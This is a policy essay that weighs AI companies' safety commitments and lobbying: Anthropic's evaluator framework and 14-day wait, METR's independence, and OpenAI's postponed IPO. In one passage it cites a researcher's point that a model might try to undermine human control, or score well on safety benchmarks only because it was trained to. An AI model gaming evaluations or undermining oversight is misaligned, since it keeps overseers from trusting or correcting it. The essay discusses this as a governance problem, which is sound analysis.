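Dividing companies into two kinds is crude, because most have mixed motives. A sincere company can also become less sincere under pressure, and a figure that is high today may fall by 2028.

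### A bad motive does not make a bad rule

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Whether the tests work depends on what they measure and who runs them, not on what shares the law's drafter owns. Rejecting the law because of who asked for it is an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it.

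Motive matters when readers have to take someone's word. In September, Amodei argued for a slowdown partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Few outsiders could check this, so his financial interest was a good reason for doubt. METR then investigated and, according to The Straits Times, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so readers no longer had to rely on Amodei's word alone.

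A suspicious motive is also a reason to read a bill more closely. Few people will study every clause of a long draft, and a drafter with something to gain is more likely to have slipped in a self-serving word, such as "imminent" in Anthropic's confidential draft.

Support from people who own no shares in the company is separate evidence about a proposal's merits, because the company's profits can't explain it. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing mostly don't qualify, since many of them own stock in the companies concerned. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is a better example. He fears that AI could wipe out humanity and thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models, which would badly hurt its share price. His opinion is some evidence that the danger is real, but it doesn't support Anthropic's proposed remedy, which he considers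 far too weak.

Supporters who own no shares in the company may still not be independent of it, because a nonprofit can depend on donors who do. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has long paid for AI safety research. Supporters should also be independent of one another, since ten professors who all relied on the same Anthropic paper add little more evidence than one.

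### Seven questions

These questions apply to both requests and promises. They are ordered roughly from those anyone can answer by reading a document to those that take time or inside information to answer.

1. Whom does it cover? A rule that spares its author and binds its author's competitors is the clearest warning sign.
2. Who pays, both in dollars and relative to size?
3. Does the company act before its rivals have to?
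4. Do its private lobbying and its public words agree?
5. Can outsiders verify what it says?
6. Can the company undo it after selling its shares?
7. What observation would show that the company had broken its promise?

The third question would have raised doubts about Sam Bankman-Fried, who could have kept customers' assets separate at FTX without waiting for the crypto bill he supported. But outsiders didn't know he had failed to do this until FTX collapsed, so the third question is of limited use without the fifth.

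The last question exposes promises that sound strong but commit a company to nothing. In the November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Because the promise depends on what the company believes, no outsider could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Anthropic's June proposal

Anthropic's June framework would cover Anthropic and well-funded challengers but exempt small startups. However, startups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs, according to Lawfare, a publication about law and national security. Developers just above the threshold would bear the highest costs relative to their revenue, which poses some risk to competition.

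Amodei presented regular risk reports and independent evaluators as the parts of the framework that go beyond the laws of California and New York. By then, METR's list of publications shows, the nonprofit had already reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic acted before its rivals had to, which shows that a company can meet these requirements. But because Anthropic was already doing this, the law would have placed little extra burden on it, so asking for the law was weak evidence about the company's motives.

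The fourth question has the worst answer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a cold war playbook* explained that the June framework proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent companies from picking the most lenient one ("evaluator shopping"). The confidential October draft bill, which was supposed to represent that framework, instead let evaluators certify themselves.

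Perhaps Anthropic's lobbyists left out the framework's rating and assignment system because they thought a Republican president would never sign a law that created a new licensing system. But the rating and assignment system was also the part that would have stopped developers from choosing who examines them, so leaving it out would suit a self-serving company equally well.

Anthropic published the framework, so anyone can check it, but the October draft became public only through a leak. Anthropic can drop its support for the framework at any time, although it couldn't repeal a law by itself. If the next draft it circulates still lets evaluators certify themselves, Anthropic will have abandoned what it proposed in June.

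Judged this way, the June proposal is a poor example of a rule designed to shut out rivals. The bigger worry is that Congress will pass a much weaker law and Anthropic will still get credit for the version it promoted.

### Embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait

In his November essay, Amodei described several things that Anthropic had begun to do without waiting for a law. He called them first steps, which the company hopes "to formalize over time". The main ones are:

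| Step | Announced | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | September and October | Outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's |
| Waiting period | 30 November | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable |
| Training delay | 30 November | The next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, moves from November to January or later |
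| Release pause | By 30 November | No general release of new frontier models for now |

Only the evaluators were a promise made before the offering.

All four steps bind only Anthropic, so they can't shut out rivals, and the burden falls on Anthropic. The waiting period adds little to that burden. If the company trained three such models a year and each would have made its researchers 20% faster, it would lose about eight days' work a year. Häggström (2026) calls the wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, six waits would delay that by only 84 days.

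Häggström also objects that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't wait that long unless his competitors do. He argues that someone whose work might destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. Amodei thinks a company that falls behind has less influence on how others build AI. If he is right, Anthropic would lose some of that influence by waiting longer alone, without delaying the technology much. But in Häggström's view, the influence isn't worth having, because the company uses it to make a fatal race slightly more careful.

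A self-serving company could easily wait 14 days, so the wait is almost no evidence of Anthropic's motives. It may be more useful as a rehearsal. Amodei called it an experiment, and an agency that had to enforce a 60-day wait would want to know whether a company can keep thousands of researchers and their AI agents from using a new model.

The training delay and the release pause cost Anthropic more. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the release pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. But Anthropic also benefited from the training delay, because its staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. And according to Parekh, OpenAI had paused training its own most capable models in September, so Anthropic did not delay while its closest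 competitor continued at full speed. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances force it to. If Anthropic needed the delay anyway to repair its security, the delay would be weak evidence of restraint.

Anthropic's lobbying only partly matches what it has said. Amodei has been open about the gap between the 14 days he adopted and the 60 to 90 he recommends. The company has been less consistent about who should pay evaluators. In September it said the money should be pooled or come from government, but its October draft let developers pay their own evaluators.

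### Who checks the evaluators

Embedded evaluators are supposed to make Anthropic's other promises verifiable. Gadinis gives a good reason to put them inside the company: in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both are true. METR published its November assessment, but without much of its evidence.

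In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR can restrain the company at all. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The comparison with bank supervisors, which Amodei likes, fails on the question of authority, because a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave.

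The other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has commercial ties instead. Anthropic pays for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not hold equity in or depend on a company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but the partners who run this work might not want to lose the contract.

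Even a fully independent evaluator would struggle with some of the work. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because it was trained to.

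Her argument applies to whether a model is safe, but much less to whether Anthropic waited 14 days, a fact that evaluators could check against computer logs. So the least ambitious of Anthropic's promises is also one of the easiest to verify. The wording still leaves room for evasion. The 14 days begin after training, so a company could use an unfinished version of the model for research before then. It could also decide that a model doesn't advance the frontier, or classify a project as something other than capabilities research.

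Anthropic can undo all of these steps. The evaluators' access ends if the company ends it, and Amodei said that the wait may get longer, but nothing prevents it from getting shorter. Three observations would show that the company had broken its word:

- computer logs of a new frontier model doing capabilities research on its tenth day;
- METR losing access, or leaving in protest at the redactions;
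- a frontier model going on general release while Anthropic still described releases as paused.

The training delay is harder to judge. Amodei said Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Unless Anthropic publishes the standard it has to meet, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a January start means the company made enough progress or just grew impatient.

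### OpenAI's postponed offering

The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) described Altman's decision of 12 September to postpone the offering as the company "prioritising safety". Postponing a large offering looks like a costly signal.

Delaying the IPO looked less costly in December, because a company that can't get the price it wants loses little by waiting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking no more than $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it had expected.

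The decision covers only OpenAI and puts no burden on its rivals, so the regulatory-capture critique doesn't apply. It is harder to tell whether the delay cost OpenAI and its employees anything. If investors had been eager in September, OpenAI gave up tens of billions of dollars in cheap capital, and its employees had to wait longer to sell their shares. If bankers had already warned that demand was poor, the delay saved the company from an embarrassing sale.

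OpenAI postponed its share sale when nobody required it to, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. The delay might improve safety, but only indirectly, by sparing OpenAI quarterly pressure to grow during a dangerous period. The training pause in September is better evidence that OpenAI was worried, because it directly slowed the work that concerned Altman.

The weak demand reported in December is less damaging to Altman's explanation than it seems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking safety and poor demand are equally likely to have been the main reason for the delay. Suppose also that the chance of a report like December's is 80% if the reason was poor demand and 30% if it was safety. After the reader sees the report, the chance that safety was the main reason falls from 50% to about 27%.

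But the delay may have reduced demand. Investors in a late private round usually hope to sell soon after an offering, so a delay makes the round less attractive. Announcing serious safety concerns might also frighten some of them away. If these effects raise the 30% to 60%, the reader should end up at 43%, not far from the starting point. The order of events also helps Altman's case a little, because OpenAI was still hoping for a higher valuation when he announced the delay in September.

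Comparing OpenAI's private discussions with its public statements would probably show the reason for the delay. Its bankers' advice from before 12 September would show whether the company expected a good price. Outsiders can't see that advice, so they can verify the delay but not the reason for it.

The delay is also easy to undo. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and can revive its draft S-1 at any time. If the company files publicly in the spring and explains what has become safer since September, Altman's reason will look more credible. If it files as soon as investor demand returns and barely mentions safety, poor demand will look like the better explanation. The evidence doesn't yet strongly favour either reason, and both may have been true.

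### Where the questions give no clear answer

When a company adopts a practice before its rivals have to, that can count for or against it. Adopting the practice early suggests sincerity, but it also makes a later law cheaper for that company than for its competitors. Any company that leads by example and then asks for a law will therefore be open to the suspicion that it wants this advantage. It could avoid the suspicion only by asking for rules it doesn't yet follow, and critics would call that hypocrisy.

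Similarly, broad coverage makes a rule harder on challengers but usually better for safety. The seven questions can't determine how much competition is worth giving up for how much protection. That depends on how dangerous the models are, and even people with no financial interest disagree about that.

Secrecy makes the fifth question hard to answer fairly. Anthropic says that some of its safety evidence could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. The public should accept the first reason for redacting evidence, while the second mostly serves the company. Outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a given redaction. METR could label each redaction with its reason, which would reveal little and let readers see how often the company withheld evidence for commercial reasons.

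The answers don't add up to a score either, since a company could do well on six questions and still deserve no trust because of its answer to the seventh.

### Reducing the conflict itself

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Companies could publish every draft bill and amendment they send to legislators, so that readers could answer the fourth question without relying on leaks. Executives could set the dates of their share sales well in advance and publish those dates, so that readers would know if an essay appeared the week before a sale.

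Disclosing a financial interest can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A chief executive who has admitted his conflict of interest may similarly feel freer to press his case.

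Independent drafting would address the problem more directly. Congressional staff or a federal standards body could write the bill and treat the companies as witnesses, recording who asked for each clause. Finding drafters with enough expertise would be difficult, since Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and AI companies can outbid the government for staff. Cotra's proposal to make evidence about risk public would help, because outside drafters could then rely less on the companies' judgment.

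The best-supported remedy for evaluators' conflicts of interest is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a possible model, tested with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The study can't separate the effect of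 the pooled payment from that of the rechecking, so an AI scheme should probably copy both.

A levy on revenue could fill the pool without favouring large companies. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. If every developer above the $500 million threshold paid 0.3%, the smallest would owe $1.5 million. Because all would pay the same share of revenue, the levy would remove much of the disadvantage that a flat evaluation fee creates for challengers.

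Someone would still have to decide which evaluators were fit to draw on the pool, and that decision has already become political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. A hostile administration could use such complaints to exclude competent evaluators, and a friendly one could approve the industry's favourites. Assigning each developer two evaluators with different backgrounds and funders would make either abuse harder. Repeatable tests would also help, because a second evaluator could rerun them. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, considers such tests as important as access.

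Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. Anthropic could largely answer this objection now, without Congress or a levy, by signing a contract that lets METR stay for a year after the company asks it to leave and publish whatever it finds in that time. Ending the arrangement would then have a downside for the company.
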